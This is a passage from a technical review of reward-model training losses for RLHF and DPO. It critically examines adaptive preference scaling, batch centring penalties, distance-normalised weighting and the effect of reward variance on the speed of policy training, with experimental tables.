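When the share of judges who prefer a response rises from 80% to 81%, the adaptive loss makes the reward gap about 50 times larger. At β = 0.5 and with equal starting probabilities, this would raise the optimal policy's odds of producing the preferred response from 1.3:1 to about 2 million:1. With the logistic loss, the odds would rise from 16:1 to 18:1. The adaptive loss behaves somewhat like the hinge loss, since both have a straight section and react abruptly to the vote share, but its threshold is at 80% rather than the hinge loss's 50%.

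The last column shows a variant in which Hong and colleagues replace ρ₀τ with ρ₀τ². The best τ is then (log 2 − H(p))/(2ρ₀), or the lower bound if that is larger. For ρ₀ = 0.2, τ rises smoothly with the majority and never exceeds 1.73, so the variant needs no upper bound. Majorities below about 91% get smaller reward gaps than under the logistic loss, and larger majorities get bigger ones. This gradual change matches the stated aim better than a sudden switch.

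The proposition treats one pair in isolation, but the best gaps for different pairs can conflict. Suppose judges prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, so that Bradley-Terry implies 9 to 1 for A over C. The adaptive gaps are 0.11, 0.11 and 10.99, but the first two should sum to the third. The squared loss has the same problem. If the three pairs are equally common in the data, the best compromise sets the gap between A and C at about 8.5. At least one of the two closer pairs then has a gap above 4, nearly 40 times its own optimum and four times the logistic one. A chain of mild preferences can therefore give ambiguous pairs large gaps, the opposite of what the method is meant to do.

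### Robot control

Hong and colleagues tested the reward-model version, Ada-Pref, on three simulated robots called HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper. They labelled the pairs using the simulator's true reward function, much as Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model. Training alternated between updating the policy with PPO and fitting the reward model to pairs drawn from the policy's recent behaviour. The reward model was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. In the main experiments, each item in a pair was a single time step. Every run lasted 3 million steps, and they ran each setting with ten random seeds.

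The researchers measured success by the return, the total true reward a policy collects in an episode. They chose their training settings in two ways, by the policy's return and by the reward model's pairwise accuracy.

| Robot | Settings chosen by | Return, logistic | Return, adaptive | Accuracy, logistic | Accuracy, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Return | 2,724 | 2,875 | 89.1% | 89.5% |
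| HalfCheetah | Accuracy | 2,621 | 2,865 | 89.4% | 90.8% |
| Ant | Return | 2,918 | 3,177 | 85.6% | 85.5% |
| Ant | Accuracy | 2,751 | 3,009 | 87.9% | 89.2% |
| Hopper | Return | 1,325 | 1,692 | 92.1% | 91.4% |
| Hopper | Accuracy | 745 | 1,135 | 93.2% | 93.3% |

When the researchers chose settings by return, the adaptive loss raised the return on the three robots by 6%, 9% and 28%, with nearly the same accuracy. When they sorted the ten seeds by return, the adaptive runs had higher returns at every percentile on all three robots. With segments of 25 time steps instead of one, the gains were 4%, 5% and 16%. The quadratic version, tested only on Ant, reached a return of 3,117, so removing the jump did little harm there.

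The Hopper rows are a clear case of the objective mismatch that Lambert and Calandra described. Under the logistic loss, choosing the most accurate reward model instead of the one with the best policy raised accuracy by about a point and cut the return by 44%. Hong and colleagues say that their adaptive loss reduces this problem, so that developers can choose a reward model by accuracy alone. The evidence for this is uneven. With the adaptive loss, choosing by accuracy barely lowered the return on HalfCheetah, but still reduced it by a third on Hopper. On Ant, it lowered the return by about 170 points under both losses.

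#### Other explanations for the gain

A larger overall scale is one possible explanation, since τ above 1 widens the optimal reward gaps. But this is unlikely, because the appendix lists advantage normalisation, though it doesn't mention reward normalisation. PPO updates a policy using advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than expected. Normalising them to a fixed mean and variance in each batch largely removes the effect of multiplying every reward by a constant. These tasks also have no KL penalty that a larger scale could outweigh. Scale could still have some influence through the network that predicts future rewards, or through the cap on gradient size. But in the best runs on Ant and Hopper, the upper bound on τ was only 1, so the loss never pushed a correctly ordered pair harder than the logistic loss would.

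The amount of tuning is a more serious concern, because the adaptive loss has three extra settings. Hong and colleagues fixed the lower bound at 0.1 and tried two upper bounds and three values of ρ₀, so a full grid has six times as many combinations as the grid for the logistic loss. Choosing the highest return from a larger set raises the expected result even if the extra settings do nothing useful. Hong and colleagues also report that performance is sensitive to ρ. The adaptive loss's lead at every percentile suggests a real effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

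The experiment also doesn't test Proposition 3.1, which is about divided judges. The simulator always marks the step with the higher true reward as preferred, so there is no disagreement, and an infinite gap is optimal under both losses. On Ant, the adaptive reward model did learn smaller gaps than the logistic one for ambiguous pairs, which here means pairs whose true rewards are close together, and larger gaps for pairs whose true rewards are far apart. Both sets of settings chosen for Ant had an upper bound of 1, so the larger gaps probably came indirectly, from the stronger push on misranked pairs or from differences in the number of epochs and the learning rate.

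Hong and colleagues also show that τ rises with the true difference in reward, and take this as evidence that the method adapts to preference strength. But τ follows the size of the gap between the model's rewards, so the result shows that this gap was larger where the true difference was larger, not that τ contributed to it. A pair that the model ranks in the wrong order by a wide margin also gets a large τ.

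Robot control also differs from language modelling in the number of rewards per episode. A robot's policy is trained to maximise the sum of rewards over many steps, so it can trade one large reward against several small ones, and uneven reward gaps affect that trade even without a KL penalty. A language model usually gets one reward for the whole response. Better returns on Hopper are therefore weak evidence about a language policy trained with a fixed β.

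### Language models, through DPO only

For language, Hong and colleagues built the loss into DPO and called the result Ada-DPO. Let Δ be the change in the policy's log-odds for the preferred response, compared with the starting model. DPO minimises −log σ(βΔ), and Ada-DPO minimises

−τ log σ(Δ/τ) + ρτ.

So 1/τ takes the place of β, with a separate value for each pair. In the best summarisation run, τ ranged from 0.1 to 4, equivalent to a β of 10 for the pairs with the smallest changes and 0.25 for those with the largest. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out that β in ordinary DPO also multiplies the gradient, so the gradient weight starts at β/2 for every pair. In Ada-DPO, the τ in front of the loss cancels the 1/τ in the gradient, so the weight starts at ½ and a change in τ doesn't directly slow the learning.

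The experiments used Llama-2 7B on summaries of Reddit posts and on single-turn dialogue. A language model compared each policy's answers with those of the starting model, and an answer counted as a win only if it won in both orders of presentation. Ada-DPO had a higher win rate than DPO, IPO and SLiC on both tasks, and its pairwise accuracy was similar to theirs. Ada-DPO also beat DPO when the researchers chose models by accuracy instead of win rate.

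The margins were small where the paper gives exact numbers. The quadratic version of Ada-DPO won 56.0% of dialogue comparisons and DPO won 53.4%. On 800 test prompts, that is 448 wins against 427, and each percentage has a standard error of about 1.8 points. In the version published at NeurIPS, Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they ran the language experiments with only one seed. They also chose Ada-DPO's settings from four times as many combinations as DPO's. They name the judge as Claude 2 in the June 2024 preprint and Claude 3 in the published version, but both versions give the same win rates to two decimal places, so one of the names is probably a mistake.

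Two pairs of summaries illustrate the effect of the loss. In the first pair, the rejected summary keeps repeating the word "obnoxiously". In the second, the two summaries of a post about a relationship differ by only a few words. DPO learned a reward gap of 1.13 for the first pair and 0.385 for the second, while Ada-DPO learned 30.4 and 0.031. These figures may be in different units, because DPO's rewards normally include the factor β, which Ada-DPO absorbs into τ. The ratio between the two gaps avoids this problem, and it was about 3 for DPO and nearly 1,000 for Ada-DPO. It is reasonable to ignore the difference between two nearly identical summaries. Across the whole dataset, though, the pairs were separated less sharply. About 40% of them reached the upper bound of 4 on τ, and the average τ rose only from roughly 3.0 to 3.6 as the annotators' confidence in their choice increased from 1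 to 4.

Hong and colleagues did not train a separate reward model for language, so they did not test the case that matters most for RLHF, in which a language policy is trained by reinforcement learning against adaptive rewards with a fixed KL coefficient. A jump in the reward gap from 0.14 to 7 would also do the most damage in that case.

### Later ways to set a scale for each pair

Most later work has varied β in DPO instead of the scale of a separate reward model. *β-DPO* (2024) changes β during training, but according to *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), it sets one value for each batch of pairs, and the result depends heavily on the batch size. The 2025 paper instead chooses β separately for each pair, by checking how the policy's preference between the two responses changes when β is slightly larger or smaller. *Margin Adaptive DPO* also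 criticises sharing one value across a batch, and adds that the update rule in β-DPO can produce a negative β. Its method first trains an ordinary reward model and then uses that model's reward gaps to weight each pair's DPO loss. The reliability of those gaps is again a concern, although the paper offers a proof that the method tolerates errors in them.

*SP^2DPO* (2026) has a language model analyse each pair before training and fixes a β for it in advance. Unlike τ, this value can reflect something other than the policy's current gap, such as whether the rejected answer contains a factual error, so it is closer to a strength label. (*AdaDPO* (2026) has almost the same name as Ada-DPO but is a different method, which adjusts β for the preferred response to balance the gradients.)

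Separate reward models have had less attention. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) shows that the size of a logistic update depends on both the prediction error and the distance between the network's internal representations of the two responses. A pair of similar-looking responses gets a weak update even if the model ranks it wrongly, while a pair that differs in style gets a strong one. The paper normalises the loss for each pair to correct for this distance, not to express how strongly people prefer a response.

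*Labels have Human Values* (2026) also divides the reward gap by a learned temperature, but learns one temperature for each group of people with similar values and averages them when a pair involves several groups. A group with noisy judgements should get a higher temperature, so that the same reward gap predicts a preference probability closer to one half. Hong and colleagues do the reverse, giving the largest divisor to the clearest pairs. The methods differ because a calibration temperature accounts for noise in the predicted probability, to keep it out of the reward, whereas τ is meant to change the rewards themselves and is discarded after training.

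#### Strength from outside the labels

If τ contains no information beyond the gap, measuring how clear a preference is requires another source of information. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses clues such as how quickly an annotator answered, since people tend to decide faster when the choice is obvious. Some annotators are faster than others, so the method compares response times only within a group, such as one person's answers, and uses only the order of those times.

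Within each group, the method ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest and places a fixed score of 0 at the bottom. It then treats the reward gaps as scores in the Plackett-Luce model and trains the reward model to reproduce the ranking. To do so, each gap has to be positive, as in ordinary training, and larger than the gaps of slower comparisons. For a group with only one comparison, the loss reduces to the logistic loss, so pairs without timing data can be included in the same dataset. On synthetic data with simulated response times, the method needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons to match the logistic loss. Shuffling the times removed the advantage, which is good evidence that it came from the timing information and not from the form of the loss. Ada-Pref has not had an equivalent test.

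Kaufmann and colleagues also propose a measure that would suit such a test, the correlation between the sizes of the true and learned gaps. Multiplying all rewards by a constant doesn't change this correlation, so it can detect uneven stretching of the gaps without penalising a wrong overall scale. Their synthetic experiments did not include Ada-Pref as a baseline. There appears to be no independent comparison of Ada-Pref with the logistic loss, for robots or language models.

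## Extreme scores from the logistic loss, and two ways to restrain them

The earlier sections treated a loss as a force that acts on the reward gap directly. In practice training can only change the weights of a network, and the way the network computes a reward affects which gaps grow and how fast. A language model turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, the hidden state h. The last layer of the reward model multiplies it by an equally long list of weights w and adds up the results:

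r = w · h = ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ.

Here ‖h‖ is the length, or norm, of the hidden state, and ψ is the angle between w and h. With h₁ for the preferred response and h₂ for the rejected one, the gap is

d = w · (h₁ − h₂) = ‖w‖ · ‖h₁ − h₂‖ · cos φ,

where φ is the angle between w and the difference. A gap can therefore widen because w gets longer, because the two hidden states move apart, or because their difference lines up better with w. The logistic loss on a pair with one label keeps falling as the gap grows, so training will use whichever of these is easiest.

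*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) argues that the logistic loss mostly pulls the hidden states apart, and that the resulting extreme scores make a reward model unreliable on unfamiliar text. (This is a different Hong from the one behind adaptive scaling.) The paper uses "over-optimisation" to mean that the reward model overfits its training data, not that a policy exploits it.

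### Which part of the network grows

The length of w hardly changed during training, starting near 1 and ending between about 0.98 and 1.005 in four models with four random seeds each. Hong and colleagues explain this through the gradient for w, which has size (1 − σ(d)) · ‖h₁ − h₂‖. This gradient stays small because the hidden states are close together early in training, and the prediction error 1 − σ(d) is small later.

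The learning rate may be a simpler reason. The 3-billion-parameter models trained for about 400 steps at a rate of at most 3 × 10⁻⁶. If the optimiser was Adam, which typically moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate per step, the length of w could have changed by only about 3%, regardless of the gradients. With a higher learning rate for the last layer, w might grow too.

The distance between hidden states did grow during training. It also became more variable, and a few pairs ended up very far apart.

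Hong and colleagues then blame the spread of the norms ‖h‖, which they call hidden-state norm dispersion, but this step is weaker. Two hidden states of length 180 that point 10 degrees apart are 31 apart, so the distance can grow without any change in the norms. The norms they plot lie between about 174 and 186 for Qwen2.5 3B, and between about 90.8 and 92.8 for Llama-3.2 3B. Individual responses may vary more than the plot shows, but a 7% difference in norm by itself changes a reward by only 7%, so most of the difference between a high reward and a low one must come from direction.

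### A penalty on the average reward

The remedy is batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, which adds one term to the logistic loss:

loss = average of −log σ(d) + λ · m²,

where m is the average of all the rewards in a training batch, preferred and rejected together. The batches had 128 pairs, and λ was 0.001 in the main tests.

The researchers used a gold reward model, ArmoRM, to label responses that 17 language models had written to 51,200 prompts. They then ran four tests of the reward models, combining training or new prompts with responses from the original 17 models or from four new ones. The first test used pairs of responses. The other three used four responses per prompt and reported a rank correlation, Kendall's τ, which the table converts to pairwise accuracy as (1 + τ)/2. Each cell gives the accuracy without the penalty, then with it.

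| Reward model | Nothing new | New prompts | New response models | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 81.3 → 81.3 | 80.8 → 81.0 | 75.6 → 76.2 | 75.3 → 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 84.2 → 84.2 | 84.2 → 84.2 | 78.0 → 78.1 | 77.8 → 77.9 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 84.8 → 84.9 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 81.0 → 82.0 | 80.5 → 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 85.0 → 85.4 | 85.3 → 86.0 | 79.6 → 80.0 | 79.4 → 80.5 |

The reward models' accuracy barely fell on new prompts, but it fell by three to seven points on responses from new models. Some of that drop may not be due to overfitting, since responses from four small models of similar ability could be harder to rank than those from a mixture ranging from Pythia to GPT-4. The penalty raised accuracy by about one point at most, mainly for the 3-billion-parameter models on unseen material.

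Three other losses in the same experiment help test this explanation. The hinge loss is the most direct way to stop gaps from growing, so it should help if growing gaps are the main problem. It did better than the logistic loss in five of the six tests on unseen material with Llama, but worse in all six with Qwen. The second loss divides the gap by √(r₁² + r₂²), so the scale of the rewards doesn't affect it. It did worse than the logistic loss in all 16 tests. The third adds terms that push every preferred reward above zero and every rejected one below it. Hong and colleagues expected this to increase the dispersion and lower accuracy, and accuracy did fall in every test. But the added terms also treat each response as good or bad in absolute terms, which can't be determined from comparisons, and this could also explain the fall.

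### What the penalty restrains

The penalty acts directly only on the average reward in each batch, although Hong and colleagues describe it as restraining rewards of abnormally large magnitude. A pair of responses scored +10 and −10 incurs no penalty because the scores sum to zero. The same is true of a batch in which both responses to one prompt score +10 and both responses to another score −10.

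The gradient confirms this. With |B| pairs in the batch, the slope of λm² with respect to any one reward is λm/|B|. This is the same for the preferred and rejected responses, so the penalty does not change the gap between them. The paper prints a different gradient, proportional to each response's own reward. That would be correct for a penalty on the average *squared* reward, which would restrain extreme scores. At λ = 0.001, such a penalty would limit the gap to about 5.8 for a perfectly fitted pair with rewards of d/2 and −d/2, whereas the printed penalty sets no limit.

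Any effect on gaps must therefore come through the network. The last layer has no constant term, so the average reward is w · h̄, where h̄ is the average hidden state. If it had one, training could satisfy the penalty by adjusting that term alone, without changing the hidden states. Instead, training has to remove the component along w that the hidden states share on average. This could make rewards less sensitive to the norm of the hidden state. Scaling up a hidden state by 5% changes its reward by 5%, which is 0.4 if the reward is −8 but only 0.025 if it is 0.5. When rewards are far from zero, an irrelevant difference in norm between two hidden states can therefore reverse a close ranking. This explanation would fit the results, but it is a guess that nobody appears to have tested.

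The training curves also suggest that the penalty lowered the rewards more than it changed their scale. When the researchers trained a policy against the two Qwen2.5 3B reward models, its reward ranged from roughly 1 to 3 without the penalty and from roughly −0.75 to 1 with it, so the two ranges were almost equally wide.

#### An earlier centring penalty

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, had already used a similar term for a purpose that suits it better. They combined several reward models into an ensemble, for example by taking the median of their scores. Separately trained models can differ in the constant that comparisons leave undetermined. Suppose one model scores two responses 5 and 4, and another scores them −3 and −2. The minimum is then the second model's score for both responses, only because its constant is lower.

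To remove this freedom, they penalised the squared sum of the two rewards in every pair:

η · (r₁ + r₂)², with η small and positive.

(The paper prints the term with a plus sign in an objective to be maximised, where it should have a minus.) For a pair taken alone, the penalty fixes the average score but not the gap between the two scores, so scores of +10 and −10 incur no penalty here either. It is stricter than the batch version because it centres every pair and not just the batch average, but this also erases differences between prompts. Two excellent answers to one prompt and two bad answers to another both average zero.

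Eisenstein and colleagues did not claim that the term improves a single reward model, and later evidence gives little reason to think it does. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried the pairwise version with weights from 0 to 0.1 in a reward model for text and images, and left it out of their default recipe.

### The gains on RM-Bench and AlpacaEval

Hong and colleagues report two main results: a gain of more than 5% on complex preference tasks, and a policy whose answers are 40% shorter with a 7% higher win rate. The first figure comes from RM-Bench, a benchmark that separates content from style. In its easy pairs the better answer also has the more attractive style, in its normal pairs the styles match, and in its hard pairs the worse answer has the more attractive style. They trained the reward models, which had 8 billion parameters, on the Skywork preference data.

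| Penalty weight λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The gain above 5% holds only for hard pairs, where accuracy rose by 7.9 points at the largest weight and 4.3 at λ = 0.001, the weight used for the policy results. Accuracy on easy pairs fell by nearly as much, and overall accuracy did not change. The penalty seems to have made the reward model rely less on style, which helps when style is misleading and hurts when it is a useful clue. The top row is Skywork's published model, not a matched run, but the trend across the other three rows doesn't depend on it. Hong and colleagues prefer this trade-off because, according to earlier work on RM-Bench, accuracy on hard pairs best predicts the trained policy's quality.

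They trained the policy with RLOO, a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. They sampled two responses per prompt, so only the difference between the two rewards mattered. Centring alone therefore could not have affected the policy, and any benefit had to come from changes in the gaps between rewards or in their rankings.

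In the experiment with a gold model, the gold score of the policy trained on penalised rewards kept rising, while the other policy's score stagnated in the second half of training. Where there was no gold model, the researchers used AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for answer length.

| 1.5-billion-parameter policy | Average length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.59% |
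| Trained on the Skywork reward model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
| Trained on the penalised reward model | 1,337 | 9.02% |

The answers are 40% shorter than those of the policy before reinforcement learning, and 39% shorter than those of the policy trained on the Skywork model. The win rate is 7% higher than the Skywork-trained policy's in relative terms. In absolute terms it is 0.6 points higher, which is less than the standard error of about one point expected from AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. The evidence supports the conclusion that the answers are shorter and of about the same quality.

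The shorter answers are more likely due to the penalised reward model giving less weight to style than to its smaller reward scale. This fits the RM-Bench results. During training, rewards ran from about −11 to −5 under the Skywork model and from about −1 to 1 under the penalised one. β was 0.05 in both runs, so the KL penalty was probably stronger relative to the rewards in the penalised run. A stronger penalty should have kept the policy closer to its starting length, but the length fell much further.

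### Similar responses get weak updates

*When Distance Distracts* points out that the distance between hidden states also affects how much the reward model learns from each pair. The gradient for w given above is the prediction error times this distance. For the rest of the network, the gradient has only an upper bound of the same form, which assumes that the hidden states change smoothly with the weights.

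A reward model can learn more from a pair it already ranks correctly than from one it ranks wrongly, if the correctly ranked pair's hidden states are much farther apart. Suppose the model ranks one pair wrongly, with a score gap of −1 and hidden states 2 apart. This pair's gradient for the last layer has size 0.73 × 2 ≈ 1.5. Another pair is ranked correctly, with a gap of 2, but its hidden states are 20 apart, so its gradient has size 0.12 × 20 ≈ 2.4.

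In tests on whole networks, pairs with nearly the same prediction error had larger gradients when the distance was greater. The correlation between the distance and the full network's sensitivity to a pair was 0.93 for Gemma 2B. For Llama-3.2 3B, it rose from 0.68 at the start of training to 0.93 a little later. On RewardBench, the reasoning category had the closest hidden states and the weakest gradients. One of its pairs consists of two Go programs for finding a number's largest prime factor that differ by a single letter, because one tests whether j is prime and the other tests n.

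The distance between the two responses' representations, ‖h₁ − h₂‖, affects the reward gap more strongly than it affects the gradient. If only the last layer learned, a step on one pair would change w in proportion to h₁ − h₂. Since the gap is w multiplied by h₁ − h₂, it would grow in proportion to (1 − σ(d)) · ‖h₁ − h₂‖². At equal prediction error, the gap would grow a hundred times as fast for a pair with ten times the distance. The rough model in earlier sections, where a gap grows at a rate equal to its gradient weight, left this out. A large gap under the logistic loss may partly reflect a large distance between the network's representations of the two responses.

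#### Dividing by the distance

The proposed correction, NormBT, multiplies the logistic loss of each pair by

μ / (‖h₁ − h₂‖ + ε),

where μ is a running average of the distance over recent batches and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training treats this weight as a constant, so the model can't lower the loss by changing the distance in the weight. In the example above, with μ = 11, the misranked pair's gradient becomes about 8.0 and the other's about 1.3. The running average matters because distances drift during training. With the raw distance in its place, average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 73.6 to 67.8.

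The weight is the same for every vote on a pair, so it affects only how quickly the pair approaches its best gap, not the size of that gap. A constant multiplier in the scaled loss has the same effect. Gaps still grow unevenly because the weight removes only one of the two factors of distance. In the last-layer calculation, the gap for a pair with ten times the distance still grows ten times as fast.

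The researchers trained two base models on each of two datasets of 80,000 pairs. The table gives the change in RewardBench accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the plain logistic loss.

| Base model and data | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0.0 | +5.3 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | +1.4 | −0.1 | +2.5 | +5.2 |
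| Gemma 2B, Skywork | +2.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +3.3 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, Skywork | −2.2 | +0.4 | −1.1 | +7.6 |

The gain is in reasoning, as the account predicts. In five further runs of each loss on half of the Unified-Feedback data, reasoning improved by 5.2 points, with a standard error of 2.1, and other categories changed little. Across RewardBench, most of the extra correct rankings came from pairs with close hidden states. On RM-Bench, accuracy on hard pairs rose from 29.5% to 32.5%, still far below the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy on easy pairs fell by 0.8 points. This is a better trade-off than the batch penalty achieved.

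The result may carry over only partly to training with Adam, because the experiments used stochastic gradient descent with momentum. Adam rescales the step for every weight, so it would largely cancel the effect of distances that grow for all pairs together, though it would leave the imbalance between pairs in the same batch. Gradient clipping, which shortens the largest updates, improved reasoning by 2.6 points without weighting pairs, about half of NormBT's gain in the same setting. Part of NormBT's advantage may therefore come from steadier training.

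Close hidden states can also mean that two responses are equally good and the label is close to arbitrary, in which case NormBT amplifies noise. The datasets contained few such pairs, because they came from curated sources and the researchers removed pairs with equal ratings. On data with one hurried label per pair, the method would give the most extra weight to many of the pairs that people disagree about most.

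### Two accounts of the same distance

Both papers start from a linear last layer and find that the logistic loss drives hidden states apart. Hong and colleagues attribute the problem to the size of the distances and scores, and they add a term that acts on the whole batch. *When Distance Distracts* attributes it to some pairs getting stronger updates than others, and changes the weight of each pair. The two accounts are compatible and may describe one feedback loop, in which a pair with distant hidden states gets a stronger update that moves those states further apart.

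In a direct comparison on Gemma 2B, weighting the pairs with NormBT worked better than the batch penalty. Average RewardBench accuracy was 73.6 with NormBT and 72.2 with either the penalty or the plain loss. In reasoning, NormBT scored 80.7, the plain loss 75.4 and the penalty 74.4. This is consistent with the results of Hong and colleagues, whose penalty also left overall accuracy on RM-Bench unchanged. The comparison suggests that centring is not a general way to improve a reward model.

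*When Distance Distracts* used its reward models only for best-of-n sampling, with up to 402 responses per prompt. NormBT selected better responses according to a gold model, but the reward scale doesn't affect which response best-of-n selects. Whether more even learning also produces reward gaps that suit a fixed β remains untested.

Neither method caps the scores, so a developer who needs a firm limit has to build it into the loss or the output layer, or bound the rewards after training.

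## Reward variance and the speed of policy training

Rewards can also be too close together, which gives the policy little to learn from. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Noam Razin and colleagues at Princeton University measure this closeness by the reward variance, the variance of the rewards over the responses that a policy samples for one prompt. They prove that low variance makes policy training slow, even if the reward model ranks every response correctly. Speed matters because most real runs stop before the policy reaches its optimum.

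### Two responses

Suppose a policy can give only two responses, A and B. Let q be its probability of giving A, and let d be the reward of A minus the reward of B. The average reward is then the reward of B plus qd. Training adjusts the log-odds of A, and a small increase in the log-odds raises q by q(1 − q) times as much. The slope of the average reward, known as the policy gradient, is therefore

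q(1 − q)d,

and the reward variance is

q(1 − q)d².

The gradient and the variance are both zero if the two rewards are equal or if the policy always gives the same response. The square of the gradient is q(1 − q) times the variance, and q(1 − q) is at most ¼, so the gradient can't exceed half the standard deviation of the rewards.

The table uses the gaps that three losses give when 75% of judges prefer A.

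| Loss | Gap d | Gradient, q = 0.5 | Variance, q = 0.5 | Gradient, q = 0.99 | Variance, q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.10 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| Hinge | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Squared | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

Raising q from 0.5 to 0.99 shrinks every gradient and variance about 25-fold, even though the reward model hasn't changed. Reward variance therefore depends on both the reward model and the policy.

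The figures are the same at q = 0.01, where the policy has almost everything to learn. If the log-odds change at a rate equal to the gradient, a policy that starts at q = 0.5 reaches 0.9 after about 12 units of time with the logistic gap and 27 with the squared-loss gap. With the logistic gap, a policy needs about 98 units to reach 0.5 from q = 0.01, and about 920 from q = 0.001. Policies that start lower learn more slowly because they rarely produce A and so rarely receive the reward for it, even though the reward model favours A just as strongly.

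With a KL penalty, the gradient becomes

q(1 − q)(d − βΔ),

where Δ is the change in the log-odds since training began. The penalty has no effect at the start, when Δ is zero, and progress stops when Δ reaches d/β, as in the formula for the optimal policy. The factor q(1 − q) changes the speed but not the end point.

Natural policy gradient would remove that factor by dividing the gradient by q(1 − q). For a real network, the equivalent step requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for each weight, which Razin and colleagues call impractical for large language models.

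### The bound for language models

A language model has far more than two possible responses, and the same weights control them all. To bound the gradient, Razin and colleagues divide the responses according to whether their rewards lie within some distance c of the average. Those within c contribute at most an amount proportional to c. Those further away may each contribute more, but Chebyshev's inequality limits their total probability to the variance divided by c². Choosing c to minimise the sum of the two bounds gives an overall bound proportional to the cube root of the variance.

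A small gradient at the start doesn't prove that training is slow, because the gradient might grow quickly. The researchers therefore also limit how fast the variance can rise during training. Their first theorem combines the two limits. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least

constant / (average reward variance)^(1/3),

where the average covers all training prompts and uses the policy at the start of training. This applies to the reward model's own score and equally to the gold reward. Dividing the variance by 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. For a simplified "tabular" policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every response to every prompt, the square root replaces the cube root, and the minimum time becomes about 32 times as long.

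The bound is too loose to predict the length of a real run. Its constant has eight times the square of the maximum response length in the denominator, which is about 2 million for responses of 512 tokens. The bound guarantees that training is slow when variance is low, but not that it is fast when variance is high. The proof also assumes exact gradients and extremely small steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from a few samples. The theorem therefore establishes a mechanism by which low variance slows training, but experiments are needed to measure how large the effect is in practice.

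### Why a perfect ranking can teach slowly

Pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, so a reward model can have perfect accuracy and almost no reward variance. Suppose a reward model correctly ranks all 1,000 possible responses to a prompt, but its rewards all lie between 0 and 0.001. The reward variance is then below one millionth for any policy, so training is extremely slow.

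A second reward model gives one good response a reward of 1 and ranks all the others in the reverse of their true order, with rewards near zero. It ranks only about 0.2% of pairs correctly. But if β is small and the policy already produces the good response fairly often, the policy soon shifts towards that response, which raises the policy's gold reward. The second theorem of Razin and colleagues generalises this example to almost any pair of accuracies.

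The example is less paradoxical than the 0.2% suggests, because the second model ranks the right response first and most of its mistakes concern responses that the policy stops producing. The guarantee of speed is also weak for long texts, because the theorem's upper bound on training time is inversely proportional to the initial probability of the good response, which is tiny for any particular page of text. The theorem shows that accuracy alone isn't enough to identify a good reward model for policy training. It doesn't show that accurate reward models tend to train policies poorly, and the researchers say explicitly that they don't claim this.

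The third theorem shows that a reward model that trains one policy quickly can train another very slowly. Suppose two answers to a prompt are equally good, one in verse and one in prose. One reward model gives 1 to the verse answer and −1 to everything else, while another gives 1 to the prose answer and −1 to everything else. If a policy writes the verse answer half the time and the prose answer once in 10,000 attempts, the first model has a reward variance of 1 and the second a variance of 0.0004. For a policy with those probabilities reversed, the variances swap, so the second model trains it faster. This can happen even if both policies start with the same average gold reward. A leaderboard that gives each reward model a single score can't reflect this dependence on the policy.

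The theorems don't depend on where the rewards come from. If a program gives 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one, the variance is q(1 − q), where q is now the share of attempts that succeed. The variance is highest for problems that the policy solves half the time and zero for those it always or never solves. Razin and colleagues suggest that this could help choose training problems.

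### Six reward models for one policy

The main experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia language model as the policy and ArmoRM as the gold reward model. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Razin and colleagues relabelled the dataset's response pairs with the gold model, used 33,135 examples to train reward models and kept 8,284 for policy training.

Five reward models were trained on different response pairs so that they would differ in variance and accuracy. The pairs came from the policy for 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts, and from UltraFeedback for the rest. All five models used the logistic loss with a small version of the pairwise centring penalty of Eisenstein and colleagues. A sixth reward model was the gold model with its rewards multiplied by 0.001 on half the prompts, which keeps every ranking correct but removes nearly all the variance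 on those prompts.

To put the rewards on a common scale, the researchers sampled ten responses to each of 500 prompts and divided each model's rewards by their standard deviation over all 5,000 responses. The total variance is then 1, and it consists of differences between responses to the same prompt and differences between the average rewards of different prompts. A reward variance of 0.63 therefore means that roughly 63% of the variation is between responses to the same prompt. Multiplying a reward model's scores by ten before the division wouldn't change this figure.

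| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

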